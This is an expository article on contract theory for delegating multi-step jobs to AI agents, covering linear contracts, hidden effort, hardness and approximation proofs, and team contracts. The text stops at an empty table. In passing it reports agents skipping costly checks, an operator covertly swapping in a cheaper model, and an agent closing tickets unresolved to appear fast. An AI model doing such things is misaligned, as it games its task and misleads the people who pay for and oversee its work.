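# What contract hardness results imply for delegating multi-part work to AI agents

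## Background: contracts, hidden effort and multi-part work

Contract theory is the part of economics that deals with paying for work the payer cannot watch. A principal wants a job done and offers a payment that depends on the result. An agent decides how to do the job and bears the cost. The principal sees the result but not the steps or effort behind it, which economists call hidden action. This leads to moral hazard, in which the agent, who bears the cost of the unseen effort, has a reason to supply less of it than the principal would like. Holmström in 1979 and Grossman and Hart in 1983 wrote founding papers of the theory, and Hart and Holmström received the 2016 Nobel prize in economics for their work on contracts.

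In the classic version, the agent makes one choice from a list, such as low, medium or high effort, and the best contract is easy to find. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* (2023) describes the method, which is to solve a linear program (a standard and fast kind of optimisation) for each item on the list to find the smallest payment that makes the agent choose it, then keep the item that leaves the principal with the most. Most real jobs have several parts, though, and an agent can do some and skip others. Ten optional steps allow 1,024 combinations and thirty allow more than a billion, so checking every combination becomes impractical. *Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2021) models this case and proves that for some jobs the best contract is NP-hard to compute, which roughly means that no known method stays fast as the number of steps grows. Researchers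 have since proved related results for teams of agents.

People and firms now delegate long jobs to AI systems, and some of those systems delegate parts of the job to others. If the hardness results apply to this delegation, some of these principals may be using poor payment schemes and have no practical way to find good ones.

### A coding agent with optional steps

Suppose a firm wants a bug fixed and hires a coding agent, which is a language model connected to tools. *FlowPlan* (2026) describes agents that search and read code, edit files and run commands, one tool call after another, until they decide the task is complete. Before submitting a patch, the agent may run the tests, search the documentation and review its work. Each of these steps uses tokens, the small units of text that AI companies use to measure computation, but the firm sees only whether the patch works.

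These optional steps differ widely in how many tokens they use. Salim and Khatoonabadi (2026), in *Tokenomics*, logged every model call while ChatDev, a system in which copies of a model play programmer, reviewer and tester, worked through 30 programming tasks with GPT-5. On average, code review used 59.4% of the tokens, while writing the first version of the code used only 8.6%. ChatDev's agents decided which phases to run, and they ran the testing phase in only 12 of the 30 tasks, where it used 10.3% of the tokens. This is a small sample from one system and one model, but it meets the conditions the theory requires, because the system can skip steps that differ widely in token use without involving the customer.

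The firm could ask for the logs, but it would then be relying on a record that the seller produces. *Adaptive Contracts for Cost-Effective AI Delegation* (Saig, Garbuz and colleagues, 2026) discusses a case where this matters, in which a company covertly answers with a cheaper model than the customer expects. It cites an investigation by Cai and colleagues, who concluded that customers can hardly detect the swap from the responses alone.

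### Who the agent is

In contract theory, the agent is whoever bears the cost of the work and collects the payment. A language model usually does neither, so the agent is its operator, the firm or program that runs the model, pays for its computation and receives the money. Saig and colleagues treat the user as principal and the AI company as agent. Each "action" is a choice of model, and its cost is the computation that the model needs. An earlier paper, *Incentivizing Quality Text Generation via Statistical Contracts* (2024), had already treated language-model services as a moral hazard problem.

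The operator need not be the company that trained the model. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, Sreenivas and Larson (2026) consider specialists such as Harvey, which does due diligence for law firms, and Devin, which fixes bugs for software teams. In their setup, the agent privately picks a model and a token budget, and the principal sees only the quality of the output. The principal can also be an AI system, as Sreenivas and Larson expect orchestrating programs to delegate sub-tasks to other agents in open markets.

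Some authors, including Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) in *Teaming Up with AI*, treat the AI system itself as the party that weighs payment against cost. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen admit that this assumption rests to some extent on conflating AI agents with their providers. They defend it on the grounds that providers are mostly profit-making companies, whose trade-off between revenue and cost is likely to end up in the agent, by design or through training. As preliminary evidence, they cite a drop in the performance of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, on complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, traced the drop to two design changes: the model now decided how long to think, and a new effort setting defaulted to the middle level. This is decent evidence that a provider's choices determine how much effort goes into a customer's job, but much weaker evidence that the model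 responds to money. A wish for faster answers could also explain the changes.

An AI agent that spends a client's money is a poor match for the cost-bearing agent in contract theory, because it loses nothing by overpaying. *Agent Money Benchmark* (2026) tested 12 model configurations that could buy data online with a client's money. When a simulated seller asked the agents to pay again for data they had already bought, they did so in 52 of 108 encounters.

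*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes the view that an artificial agent has no interests of its own, so the classical source of conflict, such as an agent's preference for leisure, is missing. Its goals can still differ from the principal's. An agent told to resolve tickets quickly may close them unresolved, because nobody can write down the principal's objective completely. Better payment terms for the operator address this problem only indirectly, by giving the operator a reason to fix it.

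The model also assumes that the principal pays for results. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* that users of coding agents commonly pay for tokens even when the task fails. These users bear the cost of each step, so the operator has no reason to reduce it.

### The linear contract

Write S for the set of steps the operator carries out, and f(S) for the probability that the job then succeeds. The function f is the success function. Each step has a cost, and c(S) is the sum of the costs of the steps in S. Choose units so that a success is worth 1 to the principal and a failure is worth 0. A linear contract gives the operator a fixed share α of the reward, which here means α after a success and nothing after a failure. The operator's expected payoff is

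αf(S) − c(S)

and the principal's is

(1 − α)f(S).

The operator picks the set S that earns it the most, called its best response to α, and the principal chooses α with this in mind. If two sets earn the operator the same amount, theorists assume that it picks the one the principal prefers. This is a mild assumption, because a tiny increase in the share would lead the operator to make the same choice. Theorists also assume that both sides care only about average payoffs, which seems reasonable for an operator that handles thousands of jobs.

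When a job either succeeds or fails, the principal loses nothing by restricting itself to a fixed share, though this does not hold in general for jobs with several possible outcomes. A contract for a success-or-failure job sets one payment for each outcome, and Dütting and colleagues observe in their 2021 paper that the payment after failure may as well be zero. Suppose the principal offers 0.6 for success and 0.1 for failure. Cutting both payments by 0.1 makes every set of steps worth exactly 0.1 less to the operator, so the operator's choice stays the same and the principal saves 0.1 whatever happens. If a contract paid more for failure than for success, the operator would do nothing, and the principal would do better to offer nothing.

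Payments can't be cut below zero because the theory assumes limited liability, which rules out negative payments. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2024), in *Algorithmic Contract Theory*, explain that without this assumption the problem has a trivial solution, "selling the project to the agent". The agent pays the principal up front and keeps the entire reward, so it has every reason to do the job properly. For a bug fix, the operator would buy the right to repair the firm's software and then collect whatever the repair is worth. They call such solutions unrealistic, mainly because the principal typically has more money and is better placed to carry the risk. That reason looks weak when a small firm hires a large AI company. Limited liability is then more an assumption about which terms operators will accept, and a principal who can negotiate penalties for failure faces an easier problem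 than the one in the theorems.

Another assumption is that f never falls when the operator adds a step. Bai and colleagues give some reason to question it. They ran eight language models on 500 real software issues, four times each, and ranked the four runs on each issue by cost. Accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off, and in the expensive runs the models often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. But a run that has gone wrong tends to use more tokens, so the high spending may be a result of failure rather than its cause. An operator can also discard the output of a useless step. The assumption is still usable as a simplification, but it doesn't mean that more computation always helps.

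### A job with three steps

Feldman (2025), in *Combinatorial Contract Design*, a survey of the field, describes a job with three steps. The steps add 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5 to the probability of success, whatever else the operator does, and cost 0.1, 0.1 and 0.4. In coding work, suppose the first draft of a patch always contains exactly one flaw. There is a 0.3 probability that only the tests will find it, a 0.2 probability that only a search of the documentation will, and a 0.5 probability that only a full review will. An operator who does all three is then certain to succeed.

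With a share of 0.5, the operator earns 0.5 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.05 from running the tests and 0.5 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0 from searching the documentation. The review loses money, at 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.15. So the operator runs the tests and skips the review. It gains nothing and loses nothing by searching the documentation, so it does the search under the rule for ties.

The steps do not interact, so the operator adds each one as soon as the share reaches the step's cost divided by its contribution: 0.1/0.3 = 1/3 for the tests, 0.1/0.2 = 0.5 for the documentation and 0.4/0.5 = 0.8 for the review. These are the critical values, the shares at which the best response changes. A graph also shows them, even when steps interact. Plotted against the share α, the operator's payoff from each set S is a straight line that starts at −c(S) and has slope f(S), and the operator always chooses the set with the highest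 line. Two lines cross where α equals the difference in cost divided by the difference in success probability. For example, the line for tests and documentation crosses the line for all three steps at (0.6 − 0.2)/(1.0 − 0.5) = 0.8.

If the share rises but stays between two critical values, the operator does the same steps and the principal gives up more of the reward. The principal therefore has only three shares to compare.

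| Share α | Steps the operator takes | Success probability | Operator's payoff | Principal's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | tests | 0.3 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | tests, documentation | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| 0.8 | tests, documentation, review | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The principal pays the operator a 0.5 share of the reward and earns 0.25. At that share, the operator skips the review, even though it is worth 0.5 and costs only 0.4. To get the review done, the principal would have to raise the share to 0.8. That share would apply to the whole reward, including the part from tests and documentation, which the operator already does for a share of 0.5.

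If the principal could observe the steps, it would order all three, cover their cost of 0.6 and keep 0.4. Hidden action therefore costs it 0.15. Of this, 0.10 is the value of the missing review, which nobody gets, and 0.05 is the operator's profit. The loss persists because limited liability prevents the principal from charging the operator for failure. Without that limit, a contract could pay 0.6 for success and charge 0.4 for failure. The operator would then break even by doing all three steps and lose money by doing fewer, and the principal would keep 0.4.

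### How steps combine

In the three-step job, each step adds the same amount no matter what else the operator does. In other jobs, what a step adds can depend on the operator's other actions. How hard it is to find the best contract depends largely on the form of the success function. Feldman sorts success functions into classes, and five of them matter most here.

| Class | Definition | Example in AI work |
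|---|---|---|
| Additive | f(S) is the sum of fixed contributions, one per step | Each check finds a different kind of flaw, and the draft has exactly one flaw |
| Gross substitutes | Submodular, with an extra condition on triples of steps; a greedy choice finds the best set at any prices | An operator calls several models on one problem, and the strongest solves everything the weaker ones solve, so only the best call counts |
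| Submodular | A step adds less when the operator has already done more | Two test suites catch many of the same bugs |
| XOS | f(S) is the maximum of several additive functions | Each step helps a quick patch or a full rewrite by a fixed amount, and the operator submits whichever is further along |
| Supermodular | A step adds more when the operator has already done more | Changing a database and changing the code that reads it: either change alone leaves the program broken |

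Every additive function is gross substitutes, every gross substitutes function is submodular, and every submodular function is XOS. Supermodular functions are a separate class because they describe steps that depend on each other. A coding job could easily combine overlapping steps, such as two reviews, with steps that depend on each other, such as a test that reproduces a bug and makes the later debugging far more useful.

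Gross substitutes is the least intuitive of the five. The greedy choice in its definition takes the step with the largest gain after cost, then the step that adds the most after cost to the first, and continues until no remaining step adds more than it costs. A small job from the 2021 paper by Dütting and colleagues shows how this can fail when a function is submodular but not gross substitutes. The job has three possible steps, two tests and one thorough review. Each test alone gives a success probability of 0.3, both together give 0.5, and the review gives 0.6 with or without the tests. The tests cost 0.1 each and the review costs 0.3. At a share of 0.95, the review earns the operator 0.27 and a single test earns 0.185, so a greedy operator starts with the review. Adding a test would then increase the cost without increasing the success probability, so the operator stops at 0.27, even though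 the two tests without the review would have earned 0.275.

The extra condition on triples excludes this kind of job. For any three steps i, j and k that the operator has not yet taken, the gain from i plus the joint gain from j and k must not exceed the larger of two other sums. One is the gain from j plus the joint gain from i and k, and the other is the gain from k plus the joint gain from i and j. If i is the review, the first sum is 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 and the other two are both 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the job violates the condition.

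### What makes a contract hard to find

A full table of f needs an entry for every combination of steps, which is over a million entries for twenty steps. Computer scientists therefore consider algorithms that get information about f through queries, and they count the queries. A value query returns the exact success probability of one given set of steps. For a coding agent, the nearest real equivalent is to fix the steps, run the agent many times and count the working patches. This gives only an estimate, and even after a thousand runs the typical error is about 1.6 percentage points when the true probability is one half.

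In a demand query, each step has a price, and the answer is the set S that maximises f(S) minus the prices of its members. The operator's best response to a share α is the answer to such a query, with each step's price equal to its cost divided by α, because maximising αf(S) − c(S) gives the same set as maximising f(S) − c(S)/α. In the three-step job at a share of 0.5, the prices are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.8. Demand queries are more powerful than value queries, because an algorithm can answer any value query using a modest number of demand queries, but for many natural classes of f the reverse is impossible under standard assumptions about computation.

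An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. If a problem is NP-hard, no algorithm solves every case of it in polynomial time unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. A problem can be NP-hard even if every case that a particular firm meets is easy, because a hardness proof needs only some family of difficult cases, which the person writing the proof can design.

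When the best contract is too hard to compute, the principal can look for an approximation, which is a contract guaranteed to earn at least a stated fraction of what the best contract would earn. (Feldman writes these guarantees as factors of at least 1, so a factor of 2 there means half the optimum.) In the three-step job, the share of 1/3 earns 0.20, which is 80% of the best possible 0.25. The strongest guarantee of this type for a hard problem is a fully polynomial-time approximation scheme (FPTAS). The user picks an error ε, and the algorithm finds a contract worth at least a fraction 1 − ε of the optimum, in time polynomial in both the input size and 1/ε. Reducing the error from 10% to 1% takes longer, but the extra time stays manageable.

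All of these fractions compare a contract with the best contract, not with what the principal could earn if it saw the steps. The share of 1/3 earns the principal 0.20, which is 80% of what the best contract earns but only half of the 0.40 the principal could earn if it saw the steps.

### Form, computation and the cost of hidden action

Contract design raises three separate questions. The first is what form the contract should take, and for jobs that either succeed or fail, the answer is a fixed share. The second is how hard it is to compute the right share. A job with three steps has eight possible sets of steps, which anyone can compare by hand, but the NP-hardness results show that the comparison is not this easy for every job with many steps. The third is how much the principal loses because it cannot see the work, even with the best contract. In the three-step job, it loses 0.15 out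 of 0.40.

The hardness theorems concern only computation. A principal with unlimited computing power would still earn 0.25 in the three-step job, and would have to observe the steps or negotiate penalties to do better. The loss from hidden action may also be much larger than in this example. Feldman cites a general bound under which the best contract earns the principal at least 1/2ⁿ of the most that the job can produce after costs, where n is the number of steps. That fraction is one eighth for three steps and less than a thousandth for ten.

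Observing the work doesn't always solve the problem either, because inspection costs money. Saig and colleagues describe a job in which good work costs the agent 1 and gives the principal 2, and the principal can tell good work from none only by paying 1 to inspect. Cooperation would create a net value of 1, but the principal has to pay 1 for the work and 1 for the inspection, so it ends up with nothing, even though the best contract in this example is trivial to compute.

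## Hardness proofs for one agent with many possible steps

In the three-step job, the principal only had to compare the critical values and choose the best. The same method works for any job with one operator, but jobs differ in how many critical values they have and how hard it is to work out what the operator does at each one.

A higher share can only move the operator to a set with a higher success probability. Suppose it chooses a set S at a low share and a different set T at a higher one. If T had the lower success probability, raising the share would have increased the operator's payoff from S by more than its payoff from T, and it would have stayed with S. Since the success probability rises at each critical value, the operator never returns to a set it has abandoned. A job with n steps therefore has at most 2ⁿ − 1 critical values, one for each non-empty set.

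### Finding every critical value

*Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* describes an algorithm that finds all the critical values by computing the operator's best response (a demand query) at a few well-chosen shares.

In the three-step job, the algorithm starts with a share of 0, where the operator takes no steps, and a share of 1, where it takes all three. The payoff lines of those two sets cross at 0.6/1.0 = 0.6. At that share the operator takes tests and documentation, which differs from both starting sets, so there are critical values on both sides of 0.6 and the algorithm searches each side. Between 0.6 and 1, the lines for two steps and three steps cross at 0.8, where the operator takes all three, so 0.8 is the only critical value there. Between 0 and 0.6, the same procedure finds 1/3 and 0.5. The search computes seven best responses to find three critical values, and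 in general it needs about two for each critical value.

A fast method therefore exists whenever the number of critical values grows polynomially with the number of steps and a polynomial-time algorithm can compute the best response. "Fast" means polynomial time with value queries. The table shows where these conditions hold for jobs in which the cost of a set of steps is the sum of their individual costs.

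| Success function | Most critical values for n steps | For 20 steps | Best response | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | n | 20 | fast | fast |
| Supermodular | n | 20 | fast | fast |
| Gross substitutes | n(n + 1)/2 | 210 | fast | fast |
| Ultra (gross substitutes without the diminishing returns) | order n² | hundreds | fast | fast |
| Submodular | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,048,575 | NP-hard | NP-hard |
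| XOS | 2ⁿ − 1 | 1,048,575 | NP-hard | NP-hard |

### Pipelines and other easy jobs

When steps depend on each other, a higher share never makes the operator drop a step. Any step that was worth its cost at the lower share now earns a larger payment, and added steps can only make it more useful. Each best response therefore contains the one before it, so the best response changes at most n times as the share rises. A polynomial-time algorithm can find each best response by minimising a submodular function. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* proves that the result also holds when steps share costs, as when an operator sets up a test environment once and uses it for several steps.

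A pipeline in which every stage must work is a job of this kind. Suppose an operator has to extract records from an old database, convert them and load them into a new one. Each stage costs 0.1, and the job succeeds with probability 0.9 if the operator does all three stages and 0 otherwise. The operator earns nothing for doing only some of the stages, so the only critical value is 0.3/0.9 = 1/3, at which the principal keeps 0.6. A pipeline with thirty stages that cost 0.01 each has more than a billion possible combinations, but its only critical value is also 1/3 if it succeeds with probability 0.9 when every stage is done and 0 otherwise.

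With gross substitutes, the operator can drop a step at one share and add it back at a higher one. Feldman gives an example with steps A, B and C, which cost 0.0125, 0.0375 and 0.125. Alone, they give success probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A and B together give 0.55, A and C 0.5, B and C 0.75, and all three 0.8. The operator starts with A at a share of 0.05, replaces it with B at 0.1, adds A back at 0.25 and adds C at 0.5. That makes four critical values for three steps. The principal does best at 0.1, where it earns 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45.

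Dütting and colleagues proved that this back-and-forth is limited when the steps are gross substitutes. They numbered the steps from 1 for the cheapest to n for the most expensive, then added up the numbers of the steps in the operator's set. In Feldman's example, the total goes from 1 for A to 2 for B, 3 for A and B, and 6 for all three. With gross substitutes, each critical value either adds a single step or swaps a cheaper step for a more expensive one, so the total rises by at least 1 each time. If several changes happen at the same share, a tiny adjustment to the costs separates them without lowering the count. The total can't exceed 1 + 2 + … + n = n(n + 1)/2, so there are at most that many critical values.

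Feldman and Yashin (2025), in *Ultra Efficient Contracts*, extended this argument to ultra functions, which satisfy the condition on triples of steps but need not have diminishing returns. Such a function can arise when an operator runs a model several times on the same question and submits an answer only when two runs agree. The first run achieves nothing alone, the second may achieve a lot, and later runs add less. A greedy operator that stopped at the first unprofitable step would therefore not run the model at all. Feldman and Yashin's algorithm instead keeps adding the best remaining step until none is left, then picks the best of the sets it passed through, which is always the best response for ultra functions.

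### Overlapping checks

Suppose a review would catch 80% of the possible flaws in a patch and a test suite would catch 20%, and the review would also catch half of the flaws that the tests catch. The patch works if the operator catches its flaw, so the success probability is 0.8 with the review, 0.2 with the tests and 0.9 with both. Suppose also that the review costs 0.22 and the tests cost 0.04. As the operator's share rises, the operator chooses each non-empty set of checks once, starting with the tests alone at 0.2, then switching to the review alone at 0.3 and to both at 0.4.

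Three critical values for two steps is within the limit for gross substitutes. Dütting and colleagues showed that with overlapping checks, every non-empty set of steps can appear, however many steps there are. They start from a job with k steps in which every non-empty set appears, and add one expensive step that overlaps with all the others. As the share rises, the operator goes through all 2ᵏ − 1 old sets, switches to the new step alone, and then goes through the old sets again with the new step added. That gives 2(2ᵏ − 1) + 1 = 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 critical values. The construction needs extreme numbers, and with five steps the highest critical value is already 10¹⁵ times the lowest.

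As Feldman points out, this count only rules out listing every critical value, and some other method might find the best share without the list. One type of job that matters for AI work is pairing sub-tasks with models, with at most one sub-task per model and one model per sub-task. Suppose the success probability is the sum of the contributions of the best pairing available. This function is XOS. *Combinatorial Contracts Beyond Gross Substitutes* proves that the number of critical values can grow faster than any polynomial even though the best response is fast to compute, but leaves open whether the best share is hard to find. If each model costs the same whichever sub-task it takes, a polynomial-time algorithm can find the best share.

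### The subset-sum proof

The difficulty can also come entirely from the best response. Dütting and colleagues proved this with subset sum, the NP-hard problem of deciding whether some of the whole numbers in a list add up exactly to a given target. With a target of 10, the answer is no for the list 3, 5, 6 and yes for the list 3, 4, 6, because 4 + 6 = 10.

To turn the list 3, 5, 6 into a job, make each number a step. The steps add 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6 to the probability of success until it reaches 1, after which further steps add nothing. A research agent that gathers evidence until it has enough would be similar. This function is submodular. Each step costs 1% of what it adds when taken alone. (In the general proof, the cost is the contribution divided by the square of the target.)

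At a share of 0.01, the operator breaks even on any set of steps whose contributions to the success probability add up to at most 1, and the tie-breaking rule has it take the set with the highest success probability. For the list 3, 5, 6, that probability is 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9, so the principal earns 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891. To guarantee success, the operator has to take the steps worth 0.5 and 0.6, which add up to 1.1, so it pays for 0.1 that it can't use. It does this only once its share reaches 0.02, and the principal then earns 0.98. For the list 3, 4, 6, the steps worth 0.4 and 0.6 add up to exactly 1, so the operator guarantees success at a share of 0.01 and the principal earns 0.99.

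So the best share is 0.01 if some selection hits the target and higher if none does. An algorithm that found the best share for every job of this type would solve subset sum. The job has at most two critical values, but comparing them is hard because it requires working out what the operator would do.

The proof depends on the costs as well as the success function. Feldman and Yashin show that this type of job becomes easy when the cost of a set of steps depends only on its size, because the operator can then take the most useful steps first. Subset sum is hard only when the numbers have many digits, since standard methods solve it quickly for small targets.

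The proof also doesn't rule out a good approximation. A principal who offered 0.1 in either job would guarantee success and keep 0.9, without knowing whether any selection hits the target. In the general construction, offering a share of 1 divided by the target guarantees success, and the principal loses at most that fraction of the optimum. With a target in the billions, the loss is negligible, so the hardness would matter very little in practice if every hard job were like this one.

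### Why no constant fraction is safe

Ezra, Feldman and Schlesinger (2023), in *On the (In)approximability of Combinatorial Contracts*, proved that the optimal contract is much harder to approximate for other submodular jobs. Unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm with value queries can guarantee the principal any fixed fraction of the optimum for every submodular success function.

The proofs start from a covering problem. An operator has a large collection of test suites, each of which catches the same fraction 1/k of the possible flaws. In the good case, some k suites together catch every flaw, with no overlap. In the bad case, any k suites catch at most about 63% of the flaws, and any 2k suites at most about 86%. Telling the two cases apart is NP-hard, even when one of them is guaranteed to hold. Uriel Feige proved this in 1998 for selections of exactly k suites. Ezra and colleagues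 extended it to selections of other sizes, because an operator can run any number of suites.

A contract algorithm returns a share, and that share has to indicate which case holds. The principal's profit would also indicate this, but calculating the profit from the share requires computing the operator's best response. Ezra and colleagues therefore add one expensive step, such as a full security audit. The test suites now account for half of the success probability and the audit for the other half, whatever else the operator does.

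The costs in the proof depend on which guarantee it is meant to rule out. For a guarantee of 12%, the operator breaks even on a suite only at a share of 0.9999, and on the audit only at 0.999999. If success is worth $1 million, the principal keeps $100 at the suite's share and $1 at the audit's.

- In the good case, the operator runs k suites without overlap at a share of 0.9999. The job then succeeds at least half the time, so the principal earns at least $50 on average. A share high enough to pay for the audit would leave it at most $1.
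- In the bad case, the suites overlap so much that the operator runs very few of them, and the principal earns less than 6 cents on average at any share below 0.999999. At 0.999999 it gets the audit and earns at least 50 cents.

An algorithm that guaranteed 12% of the optimum would have to return a share below 0.999999 in the good case and at least 0.999999 in the bad case, so it would solve the covering problem. Moving both shares closer to 1 rules out any smaller guaranteed fraction in the same way.

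The steps in this job cost almost as much as they bring in, so the principal can make at most $100 on a job worth $1 million. Choosing the wrong share can cost it nearly all of that profit. The theorem is about the fraction of the optimal profit that the principal gets, so it holds even when the amounts are too small to matter.

### Compatible changes and the clique problem

For XOS functions, the best possible guarantee gets worse as the number of steps, n, grows. Ezra and colleagues proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm with value queries can guarantee a fraction much better than 1/√n.

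This proof uses the clique problem. If the steps are possible changes to a program, a clique is a group of changes in which every pair is compatible. Johan Håstad and David Zuckerman proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the size of the largest clique to within a factor much smaller than n, the number of changes.

Ezra and colleagues build a job in which every change costs the same and a set earns a small bonus per change if all its changes are compatible. The first few changes, up to a number set in the proof (say 10), earn a further bonus. The job also includes 10 extra changes that are compatible with each other, so the operator can always find a clique of 10. Only two shares then make sense for the principal. At the lower share the operator takes a clique of 10 changes, and at the higher share it takes the largest clique.

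To test an algorithm that guarantees half of the optimum, the proof sets the bonuses so that the lower share earns the principal 40 units. The higher share earns about one unit for each change in the largest clique. If that clique has 10 changes, the higher share earns about 10 units, so the algorithm must return the lower share. If it has 80 or more, the lower share earns less than half as much as the higher share, so the algorithm must return the higher one. The returned share therefore shows whether the largest clique has 10 changes or at least 80.

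Repeating the test with 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on in place of 10 gives an estimate of the largest clique's size. If the algorithm guarantees a fraction r of the optimum, the estimate is within a factor of 4/r² of the true size. Since that factor can't be much smaller than n, r can't be much larger than 1/√n.

### What the proofs assume

These proofs rule out a fast method that works for every job in a class, but they don't show how often ordinary work resembles the jobs they construct.

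The proofs also concern what happens as n grows without limit. The clique result suggests a guarantee of about 10% for 100 steps and 1% for 10,000, but it doesn't establish a figure for any particular number of steps. With 20 steps and a known formula for the success function, a computer can check all of the roughly one million sets of steps. If the principal had to estimate each success probability from a thousand runs of a coding agent, the same check would take about a billion runs, which is impractical whatever the theorems imply about larger jobs.

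The main obstacle is computation rather than what the principal knows, even though the algorithm is restricted to value queries. Ezra and colleagues note that most of their results hold even if the algorithm has a short, complete description of the success function. A firm that knew exactly which flaws each check catches would still face the covering problem. It would do much better if it could also compute the agent's best responses, since demand queries allow an FPTAS. However, Feldman reports that finding the exact optimum for submodular functions can still take exponentially many demand queries.

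The most doubtful assumption is that the operator always chooses its best response. To do that, it would have to solve subset sum in the subset-sum job and find the largest clique in the clique job. An operator with ordinary computers will often fail at this when the job is large, and will probably use a rule of thumb. The principal then has to find the best share to offer an operator that follows that rule, which is a different problem and may be easy. For example, if the operator ran the greedy procedure, the principal could simulate it at any share.

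The problem can also be hard because each new step may make later ones more expensive, as when a model has to reread a growing record of its own work. *Approximating Combinatorial Contracts with Arbitrary Costs* (2026) considers steps whose contributions simply add up but whose costs increase in this way. Its algorithms use supply queries, which return the steps the operator would choose at given payments for each step. Finding the exact optimum can take exponentially many of these queries, but getting within a fraction ε of it takes only on the order of n log(n + 1)/ε. A principal who can get these answers therefore loses very little by settling for a near-optimal share.

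## Hardness proofs and guarantees for teams of agents

A principal can split a job among several operators instead of giving it all to one. A firm might hire one company's agent to write a patch and another company's agent to test it, with each company deciding for itself how much computation to spend. In *Multi-Agent Contracts*, Dütting, Ezra and colleagues (2022) study a simple version of this problem in which each agent either works or doesn't. Agent i incurs cost cᵢ if it works. S now stands for the set of agents who work, and f(S) for the probability that the whole job succeeds. The principal sees only whether the job succeeded, so it can't tell who worked. It promises each agent i a share αᵢ of the reward.

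### The share that makes an agent work

An agent who does nothing still collects its share if the others succeed. If agent i works with the rest of team S, it expects αᵢf(S) − cᵢ. If it stops while the others carry on, it expects αᵢf(S∖{i}), where S∖{i} is the team without agent i. Working is at least as good when the share is no lower than

αᵢ = cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S∖{i})).

The denominator is the agent's marginal contribution, the amount it adds to the success probability when the rest of the team works. If the principal pays each member this smallest share and everyone else nothing, it earns

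g(S) = (1 − Σ cᵢ / (f(S) − f(S∖{i}))) f(S),

where the sum runs over the members of S. No agent then gains by changing only its own choice, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. The principal can hire any team in this way, as long as every member with a positive cost also contributes something.

The principal can compute g(S) with one value query for the team and one for each member. Each team's payoff is therefore easy to compute, which often wasn't true of the payoff from a choice with a single operator, but the principal has 2ⁿ teams to choose from.

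Hiring separate agents can also cost more than hiring one operator. In the three-step job, one operator did the tests, the documentation search and the review for a share of 0.8. Three separate agents would need shares of 1/3, 1/2 and 0.8 for these steps, which add up to more than the whole reward. The principal would do best to hire only the testing agent and keep 0.20, compared with the 0.25 it earned with one operator. Separate agents cost more because each one's share applies to the whole reward, including the part the others produce.

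### Two agents whose work overlaps

Dütting and colleagues give an example with two agents who each cost 0.25. Either one alone succeeds with probability 0.5, and both together succeed with probability 0.75. The agents could be searching for the same bug.

To hire one agent, the principal offers a share of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 and keeps 0.25 on average. If it hires both, each agent adds only 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so each needs a share of 0.25/0.25 = 1. The principal would then pay out twice the reward and lose 0.75 on average.

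The second agent adds exactly as much value as it costs, so a principal who could watch the work would earn 0.25 with either one agent or two. The loss comes entirely from hidden action, because each agent can do nothing and rely on the other.

The success probability in this example is never negative and never falls when an agent joins. The principal's payoff has neither property, because it rises from 0 to 0.25 and then falls to −0.75. A method that relies on either property therefore can't be applied directly to g.

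### Two agents who need each other

The next example is an original calculation, not a published result. Two agents cost 0.2 each. One might change a database while the other changes the code that reads it. Either one alone succeeds with probability 0.1, and both together succeed with probability 0.9.

Each agent's marginal contribution is 0.8, so each needs a share of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, and the principal keeps 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Each agent earns a profit of 0.25 × 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.025. It would earn the same by doing nothing while the other works, because the job would still succeed one time in ten.

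The same contract has another equilibrium, in which neither agent works. An agent who worked alone would expect a payoff of 0.25 × 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.175, so neither has a reason to start. To make working alone worthwhile, the principal would have to offer one of them a share of 2, or twice the reward.

*Multi-Agent Combinatorial Contracts* (Dütting, Ezra and colleagues, 2024) proves that every contract has at least one equilibrium and that a single demand query finds one. The query sets each agent's price to its cost divided by its share, so each price here is 0.8. The value minus the prices is 0.9 − 1.6 = −0.7 if both agents work and 0 if nobody works, so the query finds the equilibrium in which nobody works.

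Suppose instead that one operator runs both agents. With a share α of the reward, it earns 0.9α − 0.4 from running both, so it breaks even at α = 4/9. The principal then keeps 5/9 × 0.9 = 0.5, the job's full value after costs. A share slightly above 4/9 also removes the bad equilibrium, because the operator can start both agents at once.

A single operator helps in the database example, where the parts depend on each other, but it can hurt the principal when it can quietly substitute a cheaper model. Suppose a weak model costs 0.04 to run and succeeds with probability 0.4, a strong model costs 0.12 and succeeds with probability 0.6, and running both is no better than running the strong one. If separate operators run the models, the principal can hire only the strong one for a share of 0.12/0.6 = 0.2 and keep 0.48. At that share, an operator with access to both models would use the weak one,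 because it would earn 0.04 from the weak model and nothing from the strong one. It switches to the strong model only at a share of 0.4, which leaves the principal 0.36.

The results above assume that the principal sees only the joint outcome. With AI agents, the principal can often test each agent's output separately and pay accordingly. Ezra and colleagues describe work by Castiglioni, Marchesi and Gatti on this case. When outputs overlap, a polynomial-time algorithm finds a contract that earns the principal about 63% of the optimum, minus a small fixed amount, but when outputs depend on each other, guaranteeing any constant fraction is NP-hard even with separate tests.

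### How teams compare with a single operator

The table compares results for teams, most of them collected in Feldman's survey, with those for one operator. It adds the class of subadditive success functions, which includes every XOS function. A success function is subadditive if two groups together never achieve more than the sum of what they achieve separately. The entries assume value queries unless they mention demand queries.

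| Success function | One operator with n steps | Team of n agents: what the proofs rule out | Team of n agents: what an algorithm can guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
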